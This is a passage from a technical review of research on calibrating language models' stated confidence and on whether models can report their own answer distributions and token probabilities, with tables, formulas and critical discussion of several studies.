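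Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness from the written replies, with the stated confidence removed. The smaller classifiers did better on RLCR's replies, which included an analysis, than on ordinary replies. At 7 billion parameters, the difference disappeared, apparently because a more capable classifier could get the same information from the solution itself.

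The analysis also doesn't always explain the stated confidence correctly. In one problem, five friends watch some films together and others in smaller groups, and the task is to count the different films. RLCR's model answered 71 instead of 63 because it didn't subtract the repeats within the smaller groups. It stated a confidence of 0.6, but its analysis attributed the doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question and didn't mention the counting mistake. On a factual question about an oceanography award, the model named the wrong person but gave a more relevant reason for its confidence of 0.25, which was that the person was not well known in the field. The ordinary model named a different wrong person with a confidence of 100%.

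To get more specific analyses in mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with critiques written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. RLCR then reached an AUROC of 0.78, matching the classifier. But accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

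### Rewarding only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the risk of deliberate errors in another way. The model first writes its answer, and reinforcement learning then applies only to the confidence tokens, so the model cannot raise its log score by answering worse. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program limits the most extreme values to keep the penalty finite.

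They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA. Its accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as intended.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.586 | 0.346 |
| Probability of the answer string | 0.780 | 0.316 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.821 | 0.113 |
| Probe on activations | 0.817 | 0.019 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.859 | 0.023 |

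The trained confidence ranked answers better than either the string probability or the agreement among several samples, and it needed only one reply. The model had apparently learned to do more than report one of these two quantities, although the extra information might only be about which kinds of trivia it gets wrong.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained model on two multiple-choice sets. On medical exam questions (MedQA), AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed near 0.29. The model's accuracy on the two sets was 52% and 72%, so if it had stated 63% confidence every time, matching its trivia accuracy, its ECE would have been about 0.11 and 0.09. Some of the ability to rank answers therefore transferred, but these results don't show that calibration transferred beyond what a constant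 guess would achieve. The probe transferred less well, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54.

Damani and colleagues had much less success when they adapted this approach to their setting. They started from the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded only its analysis and confidence, using squared error. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was about what a constant guess would get. They suggest this model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become too uniform. Its stated confidence was nearly always between 90% and 100%.

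### A loss on the number tokens

Reinforcement learning scores only the numbers that the model happens to state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead score every number the model might have stated, using its token probabilities at that point. Let πᵢ be the probability of the token for i%, with i from 0 to 100. The loss for an answer with outcome z is:

L = Σᵢ πᵢ (z − i/100)²

If the model puts 0.8 on "90" and 0.2 on "50" and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. This is the average squared error over the numbers the model could sample, weighted by their probabilities. Across many questions with a 0.667 chance of success, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67".

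The ConfTuner loss trains a model to state its probability of being right as a number. If training instead labeled right answers "100" and wrong ones "0" and used the standard loss for predicting tokens, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would learn to write "100" in 70% of its replies and "0" in the rest. Its token probabilities would be calibrated, but a user couldn't learn from a single reply that the chance was 70%.

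The method needs only one answer per question and doesn't need answer frequencies from repeated sampling. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took Li and colleagues four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows results averaged over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
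| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Llama's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.50 to 0.70 after training on HotpotQA, which contains no school mathematics. But Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, which requires unstated steps of reasoning, stayed at 0.51. Although a proper loss rewards accurate confidence, training with one doesn't guarantee it. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, where its ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

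Training on percentages also improved the confidence the model expressed in other ways. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC was 0.65, up from 0.57 before training. The model evidently connected the percentages with ordinary words for confidence.

In another experiment, they trained the Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose activations it had no access to. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.59 and 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. GPT-4o had not received the training, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well it could have learned to rate its own answers. But the experiment confirms that training with this loss can produce useful confidence ratings from the question and answer alone.

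### A few high numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward a confidence level that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three recent open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high values.

Their argument for why this persists starts from the logits of the possible numbers. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states number i, uᵢ the average reward for stating it, and J the model's average reward over all numbers. The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of number i is:

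∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Training raises the logit of a number that scores better than average, but in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.40 with probability 0.02. Although 0.40 is the ideal report, the slope for its logit is only about 0.006. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the slope would be about 0.076, nearly thirteen times as large. At the original probability of 0.02, there is also only a 15% chance that any of eight replies to a question contains "0.40".

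The gradient of the ConfTuner loss has the same form, because the loss weights each number's squared error by that number's probability. The loss scores every number each time, so the gradient doesn't depend on which number is sampled, but it is still small for an improbable number. This may be one reason Qwen stayed so overconfident.

After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on the MinervaMath mathematics test than on the MATH-500 one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The published figures imply that its mean confidence was about 84% on MATH-500, where it got 91% right, and about 75% on MinervaMath, where it got 52% right. The earlier RLCR model also adjusted its confidence too little between easy and hard datasets.

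During training with RLCR and two similar methods, calibration error fell, but so did AUROC, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The eight replies to each question contained about five or fewer different confidences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the average became more accurate mainly because the models shifted between a few common numbers. That overstates the failure, because RLCR improved the ranking of answers overall in their final tests, raising the average AUROC on eight mathematics sets from 0.72 to 0.82.

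### Widening the range first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is supervised training on labels halfway between the model's success rate on a question and the outcome of each answer. It is meant to make the model use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model solved many questions in all of its attempts or in none, so 61% of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each of the 100 label values.

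They then applied five reinforcement learning methods with and without this preparation. The table shows results for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt on eight mathematics datasets and eight general datasets of a kind not used in training.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | General: AUROC | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
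| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

All five methods improved on both measures and both groups of tests, and average accuracy rose by a little over one point. On MinervaMath, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12. The correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across mathematics sets also rose, from 0.77 to 0.96. Repeating the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave similar results.

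Calibration on the general sets remained weak. RLCR's average Brier score fell from 0.31 to 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. As in the other experiments, a model's learned ability to rank its answers carried over to new tasks better than the scale of its confidences did.

The results fit the argument about rarely stated numbers, but they don't isolate that effect, because CalibSFT's labels could improve the model's confidence even if a narrow range were no obstacle. Wang and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced labels only before reinforcement learning. At that stage, balancing cut the share of confidences at the extremes from 76% to 14%, but AUROC was slightly lower with balanced labels (0.80 against 0.82). They would need to run reinforcement learning on models trained with each set of labels to show that the wider range itself helps.

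The practical gain is clearer when a model may decline to answer. For each model, Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a fixed limit, with 95% assurance. In mathematics, with a 10% limit, RLCR could answer 31% of the questions alone and 63% after CalibSFT. A perfect ranking of the answers would have allowed 82%. On the general sets, with a 20% limit, none of the five methods could guarantee the limit for any answers without CalibSFT. After CalibSFT, RLCR could answer 20% of the questions, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.

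## Describing the whole range of answers a model might give

Scoring rules do not reward a model for stating how likely it was to give its answer, or what else it might have answered. If a model names Paris in 85% of its samples and Lyon in 15%, a full description of its answers would include both cities and their probabilities, whichever city is correct. Researchers can check such a description against the model's samples, without an answer key.

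### Filling in a missing word

A description is one piece of text and the samples are many others, so it isn't obvious how to compare them. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, a paper from Apple, do it by asking how well each predicts what the model will answer next. Let A₁ to A_N be sampled answers, B a further answer and S a summary. An ideal summary leads to the same prediction of B as the samples do:

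p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, A_N)

To score a summary, they sample 50 answers to the question and another 50 to use as tests. They hide one word of a test answer at a time, skipping common words such as "the". A second language model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the first 50 answers. The penalty is half the total difference between its two sets of probabilities:

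d = ½ Σ_w |p(w | summary) − p(w | samples)|

The SelfReflect score is the average penalty over all hidden words, test answers and questions, and lower is better. For example, suppose the last word of the test answer "The chemist died in Lyon" is hidden. The judge's probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the judge reads | Paris | Lyon | Other | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 sampled answers | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
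| "Probably Paris, possibly Lyon" | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "Paris" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| "Either Paris or Lyon, equally likely" | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

A summary that includes both cities but gives them the wrong weights can score worse than one that leaves Lyon out. The judge makes both predictions, so any information it has about the chemist affects both and should largely cancel out.

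Kirchhof and colleagues multiply the scores by 1,000, and lower is better. In one example, a model answered the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics seven times. Four answers named Wilhelm Röntgen, two named Lorentz and Zeeman, and one named Becquerel. The summary "Röntgen" scored 102. Adding the other names as less likely options lowered the score to 84, and adding what Röntgen had discovered lowered it to 78. When the summary that scored 84 was changed to call Becquerel the most likely winner, its score rose to 92. Even a good summary scores well above zero, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

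Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the summaries used to validate the measure, including good summaries of sampled answers and bad ones with key facts changed. The good summary got the better score in 98.8% of cases. It also did so in 93.2% of comparisons with almost-good summaries, which were accurate but left out some possibilities or details. A language model that rated the summaries directly preferred the good one in only 47.3% of those comparisons. The measure is less sensitive to the exact weight given to each answer. A summary with percentages beat one that joined the answers with "or" in 80.1% of cases. The measure's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.72 between individual raters.

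### Summaries written without samples

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 16 ordinary chat models on 3,000 factual questions. They asked each model to summarise all the answers it considered possible, either directly or after reasoning about them. They also tried sampling answers from a model first and then having the same model summarise them. The baseline was the model's answer with no alternatives. This is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time, and in those cases that answer alone is the best possible summary.

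| Model | Questions with only one answer | Bare answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Without samples, the summaries were usually no better than the bare answer and often worse. Reasoning helped only three of the 16 models, by about 2 points each. Four models trained specifically to reason wrote summaries that scored 1 to 12 points worse than their bare answers.

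The summaries failed partly because models listed alternatives whether or not they were uncertain. For Qwen2.5 72B, the published shares imply that 67% of the reasoned summaries offered several answers when the samples all agreed, compared with 85% when the samples disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe whether a summary lists several answers as nearly independent of whether the samples disagree. The two are somewhat related, but too weakly for a user to rely on.

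The alternatives were often wrong too. All ten samples gave 1988 as the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, but the summary added that it might have been 1986. The same model gave ten different founding dates for a Colombian town, none of them in 1679, but its summary listed two dates in that year.

These summaries contained the true answer slightly more often than the bare answers did (74.1% against 71.3%). The model was apparently producing plausible answers to the question, which is useful, but not the answers it would have given.

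Long reasoning can still improve a single confidence number. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before the final answer greatly improved the number. Podolak and Verma suggest that reasoning lets the model explore its own distribution of answers, much as repeated sampling does. The SelfReflect results make this explanation less convincing, because a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was among the reasoning models whose summaries didn't match their samples. Reasoning might improve the confidence number by turning up reasons for doubt, even if it poorly reflects the model's distribution of answers.

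Summarising actual samples worked much better. With 20 samples, every model except the smallest improved on its bare answer by 4 to 8 points. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its own samples scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for summaries that people wrote from samples. Generating a summary took about 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a bare answer.

This method gives users an honest account of the model's uncertainty, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a summariser with the samples in its prompt doesn't need access to the activations that produced them. People and Gemini could both write good summaries of another model's answers.

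### Fine-tuning on the model's own summaries

The next step is to train a model to write the summary without seeing the samples. Kirchhof and colleagues collected 10,000 summaries of sampled answers to questions from either TriviaQA or Natural Questions (real search queries), and fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on them with its reasoning turned off. They tested it on the training questions, on new questions from the same dataset and on questions from the other dataset.

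| Fine-tuning | Training questions | New questions, same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: before | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| After 5 passes | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| After 20 passes | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| TriviaQA: before | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| After 5 passes | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| After 20 passes | 92 | 98 | 94 |

Scores on the training questions kept improving, but the gains barely carried over to new questions. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorised individual summaries instead of learning a general way to describe its answers. After five passes, it improved by 2 points on new questions from Natural Questions whichever dataset it had trained on, and its TriviaQA score got slightly worse in both cases. A change in style would explain this pattern better than the model having access to its own distribution of answers.

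They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, in this case the summary over the bare answer. On unseen questions, this improved scores by at most 1 point, and some settings worsened them by up to 7. Combining preference training with fine-tuning was no better than fine-tuning alone.

Steyvers and colleagues had more success using sampled frequencies to train a single confidence number. That number can be roughly right if the model recognises the kind of question it finds hard. A summary, however, has to contain the particular wrong answers the model would give, which differ from question to question. The failed experiment trained only a small set of added weights in one 8-billion-parameter model, so more extensive training might still succeed.

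### How sure a sentence sounds

Most replies don't list alternatives, but they still convey more or less certainty through their wording. *Faithful calibration* is the match between how decisive a claim sounds and how consistently the model repeats it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure it by having a judge model split a reply into separate claims and rate how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. They then sample 20 more replies and compute the share that support each claim, counting a reply that doesn't address it as half. For a reply with N claims, the score is:

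F = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − consistencyₙ|

Suppose a model writes that a painter was Dutch and died in Leiden, and the judge gives both claims a decisiveness of 1. If all 20 further replies support the first claim but only eight support the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.6, and the score is 0.70. If the model had instead written that the painter "may have died" in Leiden, and the judge had rated this 0.5, the second gap would be 0.1 and the score 0.95. The score doesn't depend on whether the painter actually died in Leiden. Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge in the same way, to try to match how decisively they word a claim to how consistently their other replies support it.

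To compare models, Liu and colleagues average the scores within ten bands of consistency and then average across the bands, so that the many questions a model answers the same way every time don't dominate. This makes it easy to work out what a model would score if it used one tone for everything. If every reply makes a single claim with decisiveness d, and consistency v runs evenly from 0 to 1, the average is:

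1 − ∫₀¹ |d − v| dv = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, and one that hedges every claim halfway gets 0.75.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' scores were low, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54, mainly because the models sounded sure of nearly everything. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate prompts, tested on five of the models, got as high as 0.66. All these averages are below the 0.75 that a model would get by saying "maybe" every time. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

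The averages are only a rough guide, though. A model that makes one claim per reply cannot score below 0.25 if its consistency covers the whole range, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset, so some of the bands must have been empty. The link between tone and consistency was also weak by a simpler measure. The rank correlation between average decisiveness and average consistency across datasets was 0.23 or lower for 14 of the 16 models.

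### The tone of reasoning models

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, extended the measure to the long reasoning that newer models write before answering. They tested five models trained to reason and two ordinary models for comparison on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. They compared the decisiveness of each reasoning step's wording with three estimates of the model's confidence.

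One estimate measures how concentrated the token probabilities are. Another combines token probabilities with activations and carries over some confidence from earlier steps. The resampling estimate has the model rewrite a step ten times from the text before it, and a judge counts how many versions agree with the original. The table gives average scores for the two models the study covers in most detail.

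| Model | Token probabilities | With activations | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The correlation between tone and confidence depends more on how confidence is estimated than on which model is tested. Over whole reasoning traces, the rank correlation averaged 0.63 when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 when they used resampling. A reasoning model's tone seems to track the token probabilities of the text it is writing much more closely than how likely the model is to take the same step again. Part of the stronger correlation may come from wording, since a hesitant phrase can itself leave more ways for a sentence to continue.

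Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that had been fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average decisiveness from 0.96 to 0.58 and its faithfulness score from 0.88 to 0.64, while its confidence, by the estimate that includes activations, went from 0.91 to 0.93. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The models had learned to hesitate and correct themselves as the reasoning examples did, but by this estimate they were no less confident.

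The high scores before that training are less impressive than they look, because this study averages only over the range of confidence each model shows. A model that always sounds equally sure can therefore score very well, and the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Qwen2.5 7B sounded almost completely sure of everything and its estimated confidence was nearly always high, which is enough for a score near 0.9 even if its tone never varies with its confidence. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express their uncertainty made almost no difference to the reasoning models' scores.

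### Training a model to state several answers

Two projects have used reinforcement learning to train models to state several answers with a probability for each. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), the model lists every answer it considers possible and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, it also includes "None of the above" to cover everything it hasn't listed. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

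The reward is the one from RLCR, correctness minus squared error, except that a list whose probabilities don't add up to 1 gets −1. Only the top answer's probability is compared with the truth, so the other probabilities affect the reward only by limiting how much is left for the top answer.

The table compares this method with stating a single confidence, using Qwen3-4B on three multiple-choice and two open-ended datasets. The last row shows how the trained distribution model would score if it always stated its average accuracy.

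| Method | Multiple choice: AUROC | Multiple choice: Brier | Open-ended: AUROC | Open-ended: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, single confidence | 0.658 | 0.426 | 0.645 | 0.609 |
| Prompted, distribution | 0.670 | 0.247 | 0.681 | 0.333 |
| Trained, single confidence | 0.624 | 0.340 | 0.742 | 0.289 |
| Trained, distribution | 0.705 | 0.228 | 0.748 | 0.189 |
| Constant guess | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.500 | 0.224 |

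After training, the distribution did better than the constant guess on both kinds of task, while the single confidence did worse than the constant guess on both. On open-ended questions, the two methods ranked answers about equally well, so the distribution's advantage there came mostly from the scale of its numbers.

Arithmetic accounts for some of that benefit. When Wang, Ma and Liu let the untrained model state probabilities without a fixed total and then divided each by their sum, its Brier score on multiple-choice questions was 0.199, better than the 0.247 it scored when it had to make the probabilities add up itself. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.645. Any rule that forces alternatives to share a fixed total will pull down an overconfident top number, even if the model has no information about its own distribution.

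Listing alternatives worked badly in competition mathematics, where a model usually derives one answer and has no obvious others to compare it with. With prompting alone, asking for a distribution lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, but training eliminated both drops.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward every answer in the list. Their model, Qwen3-8B, gives K different answers with confidences q₁ to q_K, and zᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not:

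R = Σᵢ zᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²

As with RLCR, the model does best by giving the most likely answers and honest confidences. It was trained to give three answers per question on medical diagnosis, where several conditions can count as correct, and on HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed.

In diagnosis, each list contained 0.77 correct conditions on average, compared with 0.65 from three separate samples of a model trained with ordinary RLCR, and used about a third as many tokens. But the first diagnosis was right less often, at 43% compared with 55%. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01.

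Both projects check the stated probabilities only against correct answers, not against how often the model would give each answer. Wang, Ma and Liu sampled up to 16 replies per question and counted how often each answer appeared, but they used those frequencies as an alternative way to predict correctness. Training on lists can even widen the gap between the list and the model's usual answers. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient, a model trained to give single answers produced about four different diagnoses, and a model trained to give lists produced about eight. A doctor may want the rarer possibilities on the list, but a list that includes them poorly describes the answers the single-answer model would give.

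The HotpotQA results show why the choice of target matters. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The ECE of the total was 0.44, which implies that the total averaged no more than about 0.74, so the confidences did not always add up to 1. They were much too high as chances of being correct, but they might have been about right as answer probabilities, because a model that only ever gives three answers has answer probabilities that add up to 1 even if all three are wrong. We would need to compare the confidences with the model's own samples to know whether it was overconfident about the facts or accurate about its own answers.

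## Reporting token probabilities and predicting one's own outputs

The most literal test of a model's reported probabilities compares them with its actual next-token distribution. This needs no answer key, because anyone who can run the model can read the probabilities from its last layer. It also tests a skill that training on correctness doesn't cover.

### Asking which word comes next

A language model assigns probabilities to "are" and "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such probabilities with those a model produces when a prompt quotes the same fragment and asks, "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that reported its distribution perfectly would give the two verbs the same probabilities in both cases, but nothing in the network guarantees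 this, because the question is a different piece of text.

The experiments covered three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks ranged from supplying the last word of a sentence to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences, and each task used three wordings of the question. Performance based on the measured probabilities was nearly always at least as good as performance based on the models' replies to the questions. The two measures agreed only partly, and their correlation tended to weaken as the task moved away from next-word prediction and the wording of the question became less direct.

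Hu and Levy conclude that a model's probabilities can contain a distinction that the model fails to express when asked. They left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them, and they put no solved examples in their prompts. Their questions are also about English, so a model can sensibly answer "What word is most likely to come next?" without reporting anything about itself.

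### A model and its near-twin

A model whose replies agree only weakly with its own probabilities may still have some access to them, if its replies match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without further training.

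Their first experiment uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical. The direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences:

ΔDirect = ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂)

If the log probabilities are −41.2 and −43.5, the difference is 2.3, and the model is about ten times as likely to write the first sentence. The prompted measure comes from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", to which the model replies "1" or "2". Song and colleagues put each such question twice, with the sentences in either order, and average the results to cancel any preference for a position:

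ΔMeta = ½ [ln(P("1") / P("2")) with S₁ first + ln(P("2") / P("1")) with S₁ second]

If the first term is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the model prefers S₁ by 0.6.

For every pair of models A and B, Song and colleagues computed the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's measured ones. If A can report its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own measured preferences better than B's. But this could also happen just because B learned different things from different data, so the 21 models include some that differ only in the random seed used to start training. Song and colleagues count A's advantage as evidence of introspection only if it is larger than the similarity of A and B predicts.

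The models showed no advantage in reporting their own probabilities. For the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In a regression that controlled for similarity between models, a model's replies matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a passage, gave the same result. Its 4,000 items included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models have little shared knowledge that would lead them to agree.

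However, the regression alone could not rule out that a model was accurately reading out its own probabilities. If A's replies reproduced A's probabilities perfectly, they would correlate with B's probabilities exactly as strongly as A's own probabilities do, so similarity between the models would explain everything and no extra advantage would remain. But A's replies would also have a correlation of 1 with A's own probabilities. On the grammar task, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, which is stronger evidence against a readout than the regression.

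These questions were also about language, not the model. When asked directly, models with 70 billion parameters or more judged grammar more accurately than their sentence probabilities did, so relying only on those probabilities would have made their answers less accurate. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a null result in these models may not hold for larger, closed ones. A model might also have the information but need training to report it.

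### Predicting a feature of one's own answer

Binder and colleagues did train their models, using questions about the model's own outputs. Each question quotes a prompt and asks for some property of the answer the model would give. A typical question begins "Suppose you were asked the following" and asks for the second character of the output. Others ask whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option. The researchers find the correct reply by running the quoted prompt on its own beforehand. If the prompt asks for the next animal in a list and the model usually answers "horse", the correct reply to the second-character question is "o". The model has to give this reply without writing "horse" first.

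This task is easier than stating a probability, since the model only has to know what it would most likely write. But it is harder to pass using general knowledge alone than a question about English, because nobody writes about which second letter a particular model would produce after a particular list of animals.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models on such questions and tested them on datasets not used in training. In their self-versus-cross test, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was correct 31.8% of the time after training on the same record of Llama's behaviour. The other models also predicted their own behaviour better than another model could.

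Song and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't control for how similar the two models are, beyond giving them the same training data. GPT-4o must suppress its own habitual answers to predict Llama's, while Llama only has to predict its own. A model very similar to Llama might have done almost as well as Llama, which would weaken the claim that the information is private to one model. The predictions could still come from the predictor's own answers, though, because the easiest way for a similar model to predict Llama would be to work out what it would say itself.

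Llama still mispredicted more than half of its own answers. Self-prediction trained to this level is useful evidence about where such predictions come from, but it is too inaccurate to rely on as a description of the model.

### Changing the behaviour afterwards

A model could learn from its training examples that it tends to name horses, or to choose the cautious option, and then apply these facts to new prompts. It would be using a stored description of itself, which would go out of date if its behaviour changed.

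To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again to answer ordinary prompts differently. This second round contained no questions about the model's own behaviour. Afterwards, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

This result is evidence against a fixed description, which would have kept matching the old behaviour. The second round of training could still have changed the description along with the behaviour. The accuracy was also well below Llama's 48.5%, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

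### The spread of the predictions

Binder and colleagues' calibration result comes closest to a report of answer probabilities. Their training labels recorded only the model's most likely behaviour for each prompt, not how likely each answer was. For example, if a model continues a list of animals with "horse" 60% of the time and "camel" 40% of the time, the training label for the second letter is "o", just as it would be if the model answered "horse" every time.

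Binder and colleagues then compared the distribution of the model's predictions with that of its behaviour. In the example, a calibrated self-predictor would reply "o" in about 60% of samples and "a" in about 40%. The two distributions roughly matched, though the match was uneven for Llama 70B.

Here "calibrated" refers to sampled predictions, not to numbers the model wrote, so a single reply doesn't show how likely the answer was. To estimate that probability, the user would have to ask for a prediction many times, and it would be simpler to sample the answers directly.

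The match is still surprising, because the training loss doesn't reward it. For the list of animals, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model puts on "o", so the loss is lowest at q = 1. A model that could always identify its most likely answer would have zero loss if it predicted that answer every time, and enough training would push it toward doing so.

One explanation is that the model does much of its ordinary processing of the quoted prompt and then extracts the second letter. Its predictions would then reflect the spread of its answers without any training on that spread. The model would be using its own distribution without expressing it as a number.

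The other explanation requires only that the model have a rough estimate of which answer is most likely. Picking the top answer is hard when two answers are close and easy when one dominates, so a model trained on top answers will be less decisive in the first case. Suppose its internal estimate of an answer's probability is typically off by 0.15. If two answers split 60 to 40, it would pick the more common one about 75% of the time, and if they split 90 to 10, it would do so more than 99% of the time. Its predictions would become more decisive as its behaviour did, but would be too decisive on average. A rough match between the spread of its predictions and the spread of its behaviour therefore doesn't distinguish these explanations well. An outsider might also be able to predict some of the pattern, since a prompt such as "1, 2, 3" has an obvious continuation for any model.

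### Long outputs and new tasks

Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict properties of their own long outputs, such as a story they would write. This fits the idea that a model predicts itself by partly computing its answer in advance. It can compute a likely next word while reading the question, but the content of a story depends on hundreds of later steps, each with its own random draw.

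Training on self-prediction also didn't carry over to related tasks, such as tests of self-awareness or coordination with copies of the same model. It didn't help the model predict whether its own answers would be correct either, though correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report more success at predicting the outcome of long reasoning. They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. A model reasoned step by step, then stated the probability that it would take each option. In separate runs without reasoning, it either stated these probabilities or predicted what it would state after reasoning.

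They measured the distance between two such distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

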